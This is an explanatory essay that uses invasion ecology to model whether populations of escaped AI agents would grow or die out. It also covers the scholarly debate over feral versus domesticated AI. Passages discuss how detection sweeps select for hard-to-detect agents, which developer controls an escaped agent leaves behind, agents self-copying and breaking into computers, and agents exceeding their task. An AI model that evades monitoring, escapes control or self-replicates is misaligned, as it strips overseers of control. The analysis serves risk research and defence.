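If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 69 attempts are more likely than not to produce at least one success. Making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed reduces the overall risk, but about ten times as many attempts will cancel the benefit. One success can be enough to do lasting damage, because the successful population multiplies and the failed attempts do nothing to offset it.

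Smith cites an estimate that 0.23% of the plant species imported into Australia had become weeds. Even at that low rate, a batch of 1,000 species has a 90% chance of including at least one weed. Australia has gained about one major weed a year since European settlement began. In Hawaii, about 17 to 20 new species of insects and other organisms establish each year.

A run of failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. A species with a 3% chance of success per attempt would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. After 100 failures, we can be fairly confident that the chance is below 3% per attempt, but if it were 3%, at least one success in the next 23 attempts would be more likely than not.

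All this assumes that attempts fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead there is a 90% chance that a country's winters are too cold for a species, in which case every attempt fails. If the winters are mild enough, each attempt has a 10% chance of success. A single attempt still has a 1% chance overall, but 100 attempts have only about a 10% chance of at least one success, instead of 63%. Even a million attempts could not raise that above 10%, the chance that the winters are mild enough.

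When attempts share a cause of failure, we can also learn more from past failures about the next attempt. In this example, ten failures make it more likely that the winters are too cold, so the eleventh attempt's chance of success drops from 1% to about 0.4%. If the attempts were independent and we knew that each had a 1% chance, the chance would stay at 1% after ten failures.

An obstacle that every introduction faces, such as cold winters, protects a country only while it lasts. If the winters become milder, all later introductions are more likely to succeed, and any earlier arrivals that have been surviving in greenhouses are more likely to spread.

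### Screening for a rare outcome

Countries can reduce the number of attempts by screening species before allowing them in. But when harmful species are rare, most of the species that even an accurate test rejects will be harmless. This is the base-rate problem, where the base rate is the share of candidates that would turn out to be harmful. *When to ignore advice* (Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune, 1999) applied decision theory to such predictions. Smith's thesis examines the problem for the questionnaire Australia uses to assess plants people want to import.

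The questionnaire gives a plant points for traits such as suiting the Australian climate, being a weed elsewhere or having seeds that float. A plant scoring below 1 may be imported, one scoring above 6 may not, and officials look further into the rest. In one test, the questionnaire rejected or held back 85% of known weeds. Smith assumes that it is equally accurate for harmless plants and that 2% of proposed imports would become weeds. For 1,000 proposed imports, the results are as follows.

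| | Would become weeds | Would be harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned away | 17 | 147 | 164 |
| Allowed in | 3 | 833 | 836 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only about one in ten of the plants the questionnaire rejected would have become a weed. Harmless plants outnumber weeds 49 to 1, so the 15% of harmless plants it rejected far outnumber the 85% of weeds. The questionnaire would have to be more than 98% accurate for most of the plants it rejected to be weeds.

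The screening reduces the share of weeds among the plants allowed in from 2% to 0.4%. But three weeds still get through for every 1,000 applications, so a country that receives many applications will acquire new weeds.

The real questionnaire was less accurate for harmless plants than the example assumes, accepting only 54% of them in one of Smith's comparisons. At that rate, it would reject about 451 harmless plants to stop the same 17 weeds.

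The base-rate problem is easy to miss when researchers test a screening system on plants they already know. Weeds made up 77% of the 370 species in the Australian test. If the questionnaire is 85% accurate, 95% of the plants it rejects from that sample will be weeds, compared with 10% when only one import in fifty is a weed. The test also included only species already growing in Australia, because there were no reliable records of imported plants that had failed.

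The 2% is uncertain. Smith assumed that 20% (the top of Williamson's range) of deliberately imported plants establish and that 10% of those become noxious weeds. A broader definition of a weed raises the base rate to 5.6%, in which case about a quarter of the rejected plants would be weeds. If a quarter of introduced vertebrates become invasive, as Jeschke and Strayer found, about 65% of the animals rejected by an equally accurate test would be invasive. Screening therefore works better for the groups that depart furthest from the tens rule.

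Whether to act on the test result also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the table, Australia gives up about nine harmless plants for each weed it keeps out, which is worthwhile if a weed does more damage than nine harmless plants are worth. Weeds were costing Australian farming more than 3.3 billion dollars a year, and many imported plants are worth little. Lonsdale tracked 463 grasses and legumes brought to northern Australia as possible cattle pasture. About 13% became weeds, and 96% were of no use.

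*Weed risk assessment*, a review of such systems, concludes more pessimistically that they are usually not accurate enough for such low base rates, even after allowing for costs and benefits. That may be right for garden plants and new crops, which have ready buyers. For plants like Lonsdale's pasture species, however, banning them all would have sacrificed very little.

### Failures that spread decades later

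Counts of success and failure cover only what species have done so far. Suppose an introduced plant population starts with ten individuals and grows by 10% a year. It will have about 1,200 after 50 years and 138,000 after 100, so the plant can go from scarce to common without changing in any way.

Sometimes a species needs its circumstances to change before it can spread. A fig tree without its wasp could start producing fertile seed once somebody accidentally imported the wasp, and a population below its critical size could start growing after a few more releases.

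Unrecorded failures make success rates look too high, but time lags make them look too low, probably most of all for recent introductions. Introductions of European vertebrates to North America peaked in the late nineteenth century, while introductions of North American vertebrates to Europe were still rising when Jeschke and Strayer wrote in 2005. Many of the American animals in Europe therefore had much less time to spread.

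Lags also mean that today's invasions reflect the number of past attempts. If imports double every 25 years and a species typically takes 50 years to become a pest, this year's new pests arrived when imports were a quarter of what they are now. The number of new pests would keep rising for decades even if all imports stopped tomorrow.

### Computer viruses in the 1990s

Ecologists seldom have a list of the species that arrived and failed. In the 1990s, computer virus researchers came closer to having such a list. A computer virus is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, and most then travelled on floppy disks that people exchanged. Collectors shared the viruses they found, so researchers could compare the number that existed with the number that spread.

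Kephart and White, in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (1992), compared IBM's virus collection with reports from a large, stable group of PC users, mainly in big companies. They counted one incident each time a virus got into an organisation from outside, however many machines it then infected. Over the previous two years, 15 to 20% of the viruses in the collection had appeared in incidents, most of them only once or twice. More than 600 had never appeared. In 1991, the ten most common viruses caused 69% of the incidents.

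Other counts from the decade were lower. A December 1993 article, republished as Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (1993), put the share of known viruses troubling real users at under 2%. White, Kephart and Chess reported in *Computer Viruses* (1995) that fewer than 10% had appeared in their sample, which by then covered several hundred thousand PCs. White reported in *Getting Lucky* (1997) that under 5% of more than 10,000 known viruses had caused incidents anywhere in the world in the past year. These figures cover different groups of users and different periods, so they don't form a single trend.

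Users met more different viruses even as the share that caused incidents fell. In IBM's sample, 83 different viruses caused incidents in 1991, and about 110 did in the year to mid-1995. The share fell because people were writing new viruses faster than the number in circulation grew. In 1995, three or four new ones appeared every day. If only one in twenty of those ever caused an incident, users would still face more than one additional virus a week.

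White thought most of the failures were bad luck. Some viruses had bugs that crashed the machine at once, but many others spread well in laboratory tests. Some that never appeared in the wild were trivial variants of ones that did. A new virus on a single machine can disappear because the owner happens to reformat the disk.

Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. By Geritz's formula, a virus that starts on one machine dies out 95% of the time only if it spreads about 5% faster than people remove it. If it spreads twice as fast as people remove it, it survives half the time. It would be odd if thousands of different programs all spread only slightly faster than people removed them. Many probably spread more slowly than that and would have died out however often someone released them. Kephart and White gave this as part of the explanation in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*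 (1993). A virus can copy itself well in a laboratory and still spread too slowly outside it, where users are trying to remove it.

Many virus populations also declined together because they shared a cause of failure. Around 1992, viruses that infect program files, called file viruses, caused about half of all incidents. Then PC users began switching to Microsoft Windows. Windows often could not start on a machine with a file virus, so users had to remove the virus before they could work. By the second quarter of 1995, almost 90% of incidents involved viruses that infect the part of a disk a computer reads when it starts up, most of which did not stop Windows from working. Jerusalem, a file virus that had been one of the most common in the world, caused five incidents in the sample in 1994 and only one in the first part of 1995. White and colleagues doubted that anti-virus software caused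 the decline in file viruses, because it would have reduced both kinds.

Some computer viruses also had time lags. The Form virus first appeared in an incident in 1990 and took more than a year to become noticeably more common. It then rose steadily through 1992 and 1993 and became the most common virus in the world. In early 1991, it would have looked like one of the hundreds of rare viruses that never became common. White and colleagues attribute such slow growth to people mostly swapping disks with a few others nearby. In contrast, the few programs written to spread over computer networks infected many machines within hours and usually did not return after people removed them.

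These counts have biases too. The companies in IBM's sample used anti-virus software and dealt with outbreaks centrally, and their average incident shrank from 3.4 infected PCs to 1.6 as these measures took effect. A virus that circulated mainly in homes or universities could have escaped notice. *The WildList*, a critique of a widely used list of viruses confirmed to be spreading, says that contributors reported mostly new viruses and didn't always send samples. Nor does anyone know how many of the viruses in the collections their writers ever released, so some of the apparent failures may never have had a chance to spread.

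A later study shows how much the result depends on what researchers count. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues, 2017) used data from computers running Norton security software. In 2012, 75% of known malicious files appeared on only one machine, and by 2015 the figure was 86%. Malware authors often repackage the same program as a slightly different file for each victim, so these figures don't necessarily mean that the failure rate was higher than in the 1990s. When the researchers grouped files into 800 families of related malware, 60% of the families consisted only of files found on more than one machine. All 800 families had already been observed in the wild, however, so the study can't show how many kinds of malware failed to spread at all.

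## Whether AI agents outside human control would resemble wild invaders or domestic animals

Most computer viruses copy themselves without changing, so one that spread too slowly in 1992 stayed slow until somebody rewrote it. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools. If some versions last longer or multiply faster than others, a population of agents could get better at surviving, as bacteria do. In 2026, biologists and philosophers argued about how close AI is to evolving this way.

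### Breeders and ecosystems

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring or copies they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these three conditions in 1970, and none requires genes or living cells. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that commercial AI development meets all three and will therefore favour selfish systems that seek power.

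In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the idea in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish two settings. In a "breeder" setting, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. Researchers already breed prompts, the written instructions given to a model, by varying them, testing the results and keeping the best. In an "ecosystem" setting, nobody decides what counts as success, and versions that copy themselves, take resources or avoid removal become more common because they survive.

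The three researchers think people could lose control of AI systems even if they decide which ones to breed. Selecting cows for milk doesn't make them harder to fence in, but AI developers select for intelligence. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping. The systems could do harm without being cleverer than people. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

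### How imperfect control selects for escape

They warn above all that any imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever gets around it. Antibiotics, for example, kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose a million agents are running outside human control, and a thousand of them are harder to detect than the rest. In one sweep, defenders remove 99% of the ordinary agents but only half of the hard-to-detect ones, whose share of the population rises from 0.1% to about 5%. If the population regrows and the defenders repeat the sweep, that share rises to 71%, and after a third sweep it is 99%.

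The effect depends on population size. If there were only 1,000 agents and one was hard to detect, the first sweep would leave about ten ordinary agents and have an even chance of removing the hard-to-detect one. Early control therefore leaves less variation for selection to act on.

To succeed, control has to remove even the hardest-to-catch version faster than that version can multiply, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Smallpox died out even though vaccination never reached everyone. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that smallpox is the only infectious human disease people have eradicated, after centuries of effort against many.

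### Parasites in a computer's memory

The best evidence that programs can evolve like this comes from Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built in 1990. *The artificial life lesson* describes how it worked. Ray wrote a single program, 80 instructions long, that copied itself into free memory, sometimes with random changes. He set no goal for the programs. A scheduler gave each one a share of processor time, and a "reaper" deleted programs when the memory filled up.

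He expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened. Within hours, the programs had descendants only 45 instructions long. Then parasites appeared that had lost their copying instructions and used a neighbour's instead. Some hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats then exploited them.

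Ray designed Tierra to make evolution easy, choosing about 30 basic instructions so that a program would usually still run after a random change. Most software breaks when changed at random, so Tierra is poor evidence of how readily programs elsewhere would start to copy themselves, vary and compete, though it is good evidence of what happens once they do.

Enemies also evolved within Tierra, where parasites descended from the same ancestor as their hosts. If a population of AI agents escaped every human defender, some of them might likewise begin taking over machines that other agents had captured.

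### The case that AI is domesticated

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich had already answered Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Dog breeding also meets those conditions, and it produced a docile animal because breeders often killed dogs that attacked people or stopped them from breeding.

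Under one definition, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has regained that control. By this definition AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. Companies, customers and regulators mostly want obedient systems, so a model that deceives its users should leave fewer successors. Competition need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad records.

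Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems would not necessarily be safe, since an army could breed them for killing, as some people breed dogs for fighting. They also agree with Hendrycks that systems competing and reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger.

Boudry applied the argument to the April paper in "Domesticated, not feral", a PNAS commentary that condensed *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own code, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that its designers chose the coding tests that decide which versions produce successors. The three researchers had also objected that no single breeder is in charge of a freely available model, because anyone can copy and modify it. Boudry answers that no single breeder was in charge of medieval dogs and crops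 either, and that being bred by thousands of people for different purposes is still different from having no breeder.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI already evolves blindly. It is less reassuring about safety, since some of the many breeders will want a system that breaks into computers. Boudry's other example, that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control, is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may have passwords, money and an internet connection.

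### The reply of July 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers will only be able to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model fails once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the failure. At that rate, a model that carries out 100 million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

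Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing animals by their looks and behaviour without knowing any genetics. But breeders also made mistakes, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A fault in a widely used model could affect more people than a poisonous potato, because every copy of the model has the fault at once.

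The July reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Because the worst outcome is so bad, they want regulation before anyone is certain of the danger. Boudry objects that such precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power kept people burning coal. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which brings the two sides closer on policy.

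Boudry also says that current systems want nothing and would sit idle until somebody gave them a task. The agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident had a task but went far beyond it, so idleness is not much of a safeguard. He offers the further reassurance that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. The cactus moth did not wipe out prickly pear in Australia, but it cleared it from most of the infested land in Queensland.

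Much of the dispute is about what AI would become after many generations of selection, but a population can grow long before that. Computer viruses spread around the world without evolving, and the starlings in New York did not have to become a new kind of bird to spread. A deviant agent population would grow if it added members faster than it lost them, even if every member ran a model that people had trained to be helpful. Agents that obeyed whoever wrote to them might even be easier to recruit.

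### Domestic animals and plants that returned to the wild

Domestication does not prevent a species from living without people. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) lists dogs, cats, rabbits, pigs, goats, horses, camels, pigeons, honeybees and several crops among those with feral populations. Some handicaps of domestication disappear in the wild, and others last.

| Trait | Effect of domestication | In feral populations |
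|---|---|---|
| Brain size | Smaller in many mammals, birds and fish | Still small in most mammals studied, but larger in dingoes |
| Avoiding predators | Weaker in chickens, pheasants, rodents and fish | Stronger again in chickens and guppies |
| Shedding seed | Rice holds its seed until harvest | Weedy rice sheds its seed again |
| Number of young | Higher in pigs | Domestic genes may raise it in wild boar near farms |

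Dingoes have lived wild for at least 3,000 years, so other feral mammals may have small brains because they haven't been wild long enough. Wariness can return sooner, perhaps partly because animals learn it. Weedy rice in the United States regained the ability to shed seed through changes in genes other than the best-known one that farmers' selection had altered. A population can therefore regain a lost ability without reversing the change that removed it.

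Some traits that people selected for their own benefit also help in the wild. Gering and colleagues suspect that this is often true of genes for growing fast or having many young, particularly while a feral population is establishing and expanding. This weakens the argument from domestication. AI companies train models to write code, find faults in software and work for long periods without help, because customers pay for these skills. An agent could use the same skills to get onto another computer and stay there.

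Other trained habits, such as asking for permission, reporting honestly what it has done and stopping on request, should hinder an escaped agent. These habits may last for a while, since escaping does not change a model's weights. However, agents in a deviant population have already acted against their instructions, so a model's usual behaviour is a poor guide to theirs.

Feral populations also often have mixed ancestry. Of 23 crops that became weeds or invaders, about half descend from a single domestic line, and the rest from crosses between crop varieties or with wild relatives. California's wild radish, a cross between the crop and a weed, has displaced both parents. But crosses can also do worse, as those between farmed and wild salmon often do. Agents might combine a commercial model with tools written by criminals, and the combination could do better or worse than the original.

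Gering and colleagues reviewed domestic species that succeeded in the wild, so their list can't show how many escapes fail. The budgerigars that escaped in Britain died out, and many other escaped pets must have too. An animal that escapes confinement also loses the food and shelter its keeper provided. An escaped agent would likewise lose the computers, electricity and accounts its operator provided.

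### What an escaped agent would leave behind

Applying the enemy release hypothesis to agents means asking what limits them now and whether escape would remove those limits. Crawley and Tanaka treat the environment's defences as one factor in how many agents a population loses. The comparison below instead considers each limit separately. It is an inference from how agents run, not a study result, and the answers depend on how the agent escaped.

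| What limits the agent | It uses a commercial model through a stolen key | It runs a copied model on computers it has broken into |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by the developer | Keeps it, because every request goes through the developer's servers | Leaves it behind |
| Shutdown | Leaves the operator's controls behind, but the developer can still cut it off | Leaves it behind, but meets owners who can switch off their machines |
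| Revoked access | Keeps it, because cancelling the key stops every agent that uses it | Leaves it behind for the model, but meets owners who can change passwords |
| Cost of computing | Keeps it, although somebody else pays until they notice the bill | Keeps it, because the model still needs powerful machines |
| Security teams | Meets new ones at each target | Meets new ones at each target |
| Competing agents | Meets new ones | Meets new ones |

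An agent with a stolen key has therefore escaped much less than it seems, like a caged bird that has flown into the next room. An agent with its own copy of a model leaves behind the defences designed most closely for it, such as a developer's system for spotting suspicious requests, much as an introduced plant leaves behind its specialist enemies. Security teams are more like generalist enemies, because they try to remove any intruder, whether a person, an ordinary computer virus or an AI agent.

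The cost of computing is more like a food shortage than an enemy. It limits agents everywhere, and agents that break into more computers to ease the shortage give defenders more chances to detect them. Competing agents could be enemies, if they remove intruders or take over their machines, or rivals for the same computing power. Either way, they could hinder a newcomer as established plants hinder an alien seedling.

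Losing its old limits helps a population only if the new ones remove fewer members, which is the difference between enemy loss and enemy release. Suppose each agent starts a new one every ten days on average, or 0.10 a day per agent. Monitoring at home would have removed 0.20 a day per agent. Outside, security teams remove 0.06 and machine owners another 0.06. The agents have left all their old limits behind and their losses have fallen by 40%, to 0.12 a day, but losses still exceed additions, so the population shrinks.

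If machine owners become half as effective, losses fall to 0.09 and the population tends to grow. By Geritz's formula, a single agent's line would still die out 90% of the time. These rates are invented, and real ones would change as both sides learned. But they show why we can't predict whether an agent's population will grow from a list of the controls it has escaped.

### Where agents differ from living things

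Unlike a plant, which can't choose where its seeds land, an AI agent can plan how it spreads. It could look for poorly defended machines, wait until a security team is busy, or put copies in places that are unlikely to fail together. Good planning would make the early losses that destroy most small populations less likely. It would also let agents choose which changes to make to themselves instead of waiting for useful ones to arise by chance. Boudry and Friederich point out that such evolution would not be blind and so need not produce selfishness, but this offers little reassurance if the agents plan to avoid being shut down.

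Agents can also copy themselves exactly, so a single agent needs no mate and its descendants don't suffer from inbreeding. However, exact copies share every weakness, so a single countermeasure, such as a detection method or the revocation of a shared key, could remove them all. Perfect copying also produces no differences for selection to act on, so agents could evolve only if they differed in something else they pass on, such as their instructions, memories or tools.

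Living things mostly can't inherit what their parents learned. A lizard that finds a safe route across Cincinnati doesn't pass it on in its genes, but an agent that discovers a security hole can tell every other agent at once how to exploit it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria that acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, and notes that an AI system could also search the internet for the code it needs. In the earlier example, the hard-to-detect agents took three sweeps to become 99% of the population. If they could share how they avoid detection, the other agents might adopt the method before the second sweep.

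Defenders can adapt deliberately too. European plants in North America took centuries to accumulate new diseases, but a security team can sometimes fix a vulnerability within hours and tell others how. The developer of an escaped model also has the original and can test defences against it. The Australian authorities, by contrast, needed 13 years to import the moth successfully. Any period of release from enemies could therefore be much shorter for agents than for plants.

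Boudry expects obedient AI systems to hunt feral ones, in an arms race like the one between computer viruses and anti-virus software. That race has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, which is encouraging. But for most of that time people had to write each new virus, and the viruses did not look for new security holes themselves. Defenders also have to persuade the owners of millions of machines to install each fix, while feral agents need to find only some of the machines without it.

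### Measuring the risk in advance

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to use in regulation unless officials can tell when a system is moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter published in PNAS eight days after the July reply, propose that developers check for five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without a person
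- whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting or retraining itself
- whether rewards, market success or avoiding removal favour some versions over others
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or a cloud computing account

All five matter together, because a system that copies itself but never changes can spread but can't evolve, and one that changes but can't copy itself is easier to contain. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep records of each version's ancestry. They want release rules that, for example, bar a system from renting cloud computers itself, bar it from deploying itself without supervision, and require tests that it shuts down when told to.

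Records of ancestry would help investigators find which other systems share a fault. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of their examples are prohibitions that give no figure for how much copying or variation is too much. Their rules also depend on developers following them, so they would do little about a freely available model that a criminal had modified.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) takes a more mathematical approach, deriving three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. The indicators illustrate a method that others could extend. A population model relates a population's growth to its gains and losses, so an indicator based on one can warn of growth while the population is still small. An ecosystem model describes how several populations affect one another, and can help estimate whether an increase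 in one kind of agent would die away or upset the whole system.

Such indicators depend on accurate counts. If defenders find half of the new agents but nearly all of the ones that disappear, a growing population can appear to be shrinking. Agents that hide well are the most likely to be missed, and selection would favour them.

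## When a population of AI agents would grow or die out

Crawley and Tanaka propose a model in which a large group of AI agents can grow where a small group of the same agents would die out. They built it to show which quantities matter and how to measure them, and don't offer it as a forecast for any real population.

The model tracks N, the number of units in a deviant agent population. A unit is one active system with its own model, tools, memory and computing budget. The mix of units stays the same as N changes, so the agents don't improve or evolve. Each time interval is as long as an average attempt to add units.

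After a successful attempt, the population gains κ (kappa) new members for each existing one, so it doubles if κ is 1. During each interval, it loses a share μ (mu) of its members. If μ is 0.2, a fifth of them drop out.

### Agents that work alone

Suppose first that each agent makes its own attempts, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. In each interval, the population should gain κqN members and lose μN, so its expected size changes by N(κq − μ) and grows if q is greater than μ/κ.

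With κ at 1 and μ at 0.2, agents have to succeed more than 20% of the time for the population to grow. If they succeed only 10% of the time, a population of 1,000 gains 100 and loses 200, while a population of ten gains one and loses two. Both shrink by a tenth. A larger population is less likely to die out through bad luck, but its size doesn't affect whether it tends to grow, so there is no critical population size.

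### Agents that work together

In the second version, all the agents work on one joint attempt in each interval. It succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN members. The expected size changes by N[κp(N) − μ], so the population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. This condition has the same form as the earlier one, except that p(N) rises with the number of agents.

To estimate how fast it rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Some attempts need only a few correct steps and others need many. They assume that searching one step deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved. Each extra step also multiplies the work. If there are ten options at every step, searching one step deeper takes ten times as much work, which ten times as many agents can do if they divide the search without overlapping.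 The chance of failure therefore falls by the same fraction each time the population becomes ten times larger, or each time it doubles:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

N_ref is a population size that somebody has tested, p_ref is the success rate at that size, and β (beta) measures how much the agents gain from collaborating.

In the paper's main example, a laboratory has tested 16 agents and found that they succeed 10% of the time. β is 0.035, so doubling the population cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4%, from 90% to 87.8%. The ratio μ/κ is 0.2. The paper does not give κ and μ separately, so the last column below assumes that κ is 1 and μ is 0.2.

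| Agents | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Expected change per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 32 | 12.2% | −7.8% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −4.4% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

The critical size is the N at which p(N) equals μ/κ. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the example, this is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. In the laboratory, the 16 agents would fail to sustain themselves, but a population of 1,000 copies of the same agents would tend to grow. Ecologists would call this a strong Allee effect.

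Growth just above the threshold is slow. A population of 1,000 would take about 23 intervals to double. Growth then speeds up because each new member makes the next attempt slightly more likely to succeed. If μ is at least as large as κ, there is no critical size, and the population can't grow even if every attempt succeeds.

### Enemies, numbers and failures in one formula

All three generalisations about introduced species fit this formula. Enemies correspond to the losses, μ, whether from a developer's monitoring or from security teams elsewhere. Propagule pressure corresponds to the starting size, and failed introductions to populations that start below the threshold.

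Enemy release is then a fall in μ, and its effect can be very large. The table below applies the paper's formula to Crawley and Tanaka's example, changing only the losses. They do not report these results.

| Losses compared with the example | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| Half | 16 |
| 10% lower | about 230 |
| Unchanged | 463 |
| 10% higher | about 950 |
| 50% higher | about 21,000 |
| Double | about 1.7 million |
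| Five times as high | none, because no population grows |

If losses halve, the 16 agents that were dying out are exactly at the threshold. If losses double, the threshold rises to about 1.7 million.

The earlier calculations for repeated introductions gave every attempt the same chance of success, but in this formula the chance depends on the group's size. A hundred groups of 16 agents could die out without giving us any reason to expect a group of 1,000 to do the same. We can't apply the tens rule to agents without asking how large the failed groups were.

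Repeated small releases can also build a population large enough to grow on its own. Cadotte (2026) points out in *Evolutionary AI Control* that a lineage whose members don't replace themselves dies out, but total numbers can still grow if new members keep arriving from elsewhere. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, with κ at 1, four new agents per interval would keep a population at about 77. Five per interval would eventually carry it past 463, after which it could grow without further arrivals.

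The threshold is so sensitive because collaboration adds little in this example. When each doubling barely improves the chance of success, it takes many doublings to offset a small increase in losses. If β were 0.328, the highest value that Crawley and Tanaka estimated from benchmark results, the threshold would be 23, and doubling the losses would raise it only to 55.

With a β near 0.035, the formula can be used to predict whether a particular population will grow only if the losses are known to within a few per cent, and nobody has measured them for a population of escaped agents. If an estimate of the losses could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the threshold could be anywhere between 16 and 1.7 million. Errors in κ matter just as much, since halving κ has the same effect as doubling μ.

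The direction of the effects is more reliable. Defenders might raise the threshold a great deal by removing agents a little faster, and a small lapse might lower it just as much. Better models lower it too. If the 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would fall from 463 to 90.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a population loses the same share of its members at every size, but a large population is easier to notice. In the example, each doubling of the population raises the chance of success by about two percentage points. If κ were 1 and each doubling also raised the share lost by three percentage points, no population would ever grow. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting μ vary with N to cover such cases.

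The share of agents lost could also fall as the population grows. If a security team can remove at most 50 agents per interval, it removes half of a population of 100 but only 5% of a population of 1,000. Predators that eat a fixed number of prey have the same effect on animal populations. We don't know which effect would be stronger for agents. It probably depends on whether defenders have to remove agents one at a time or can remove them all at once, such as by cancelling a shared key.

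κ is constant too, which amounts to assuming unlimited computers, stolen keys and recruits. In practice the easiest targets would run out first. A population above the threshold would then grow until additions fell to the level of losses, and would level off instead of growing for ever.

The equation also leaves out chance, because it tracks only the expected size of the population. This matters more here than for birds or beetles, because all the agents depend on the same attempt. Take a population at the threshold of 463, with κ at 1 and μ at 0.2. A success, which has a 20% chance, multiplies the population by 1.8 after losses, and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. These outcomes average out to no change, but five attempts will typically include one success and four failures, which leaves the population about a quarter smaller. The population would need about 7,800 members for its typical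 size, rather than its average size, to hold steady.

The gap between typical and average outcomes shrinks if each success adds less to the population. If a success added only a tenth and each interval removed only 2%, the ratio μ/κ would be the same, but one success and four failures would leave the population almost unchanged. The ratio alone therefore doesn't determine how dangerous bad luck is.

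More collaboration does not always produce more useful work, because agents can repeat one another's searches, wait for a coordinator or flood a shared channel with messages. Crawley and Tanaka recalculated their example for three such cases.

| How useful work changes with the number of agents | Sizes at which the population grows |
|---|---|
| In proportion (main example) | above about 463 |
| More slowly than the number of agents | above about 1,714 |
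| Levels off because of a bottleneck | above about 550 |
| Falls once there are too many agents | between about 761 and 2,610 |

In the last case, a population could become too large to grow. Crawley and Tanaka note that this can happen only if the agents can't avoid congestion. If they can split into separate groups or leave some members idle, their useful work levels off instead of falling.

There is little data on collaboration. The best available results come from OpenAI, which reported how often 1, 4 and 16 agents running its GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded on two benchmarks. In one, agents try to exploit a known software flaw, and in the other, they try to find obscure information on the web. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to these results at five settings for how long the model reasons. β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 for the software flaws and from 0.113 to 0.328 for the web searches. With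 the other numbers in the example unchanged, those values give thresholds from about 1,800 down to 23.

Each fit rests on only three points, and many other curves would pass close to them but give very different results at 1,000 agents. Neither benchmark measures whether agents can add members to a population. On a different task, reproducing software, Zhan and colleagues (cited by Crawley and Tanaka) found that success kept rising with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. But extra agents might help much less with tasks whose steps must be done in order.

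### Enlarging populations step by step

Testing a few agents can't show that many would be safe, so Crawley and Tanaka propose two methods. In what they call ecological red teaming, testers would measure how agents' success at breaking into systems or escaping changes with population size. They would also estimate how many extra agents the captured computers could support and how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised ones. Population pacing means gradually increasing the number of agents in a controlled environment, estimating the critical size from the results and keeping real deployments below it.

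They want laboratories to repeat the estimate for each new generation of models, because a more capable model has a lower threshold. They see this as a complement to slowing capability growth, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed.

The case for larger tests is strong, because companies already deploy far more agents than they have tested. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16. Agents that can work together on a mathematics project can presumably work together on an attack, although the settings differ.

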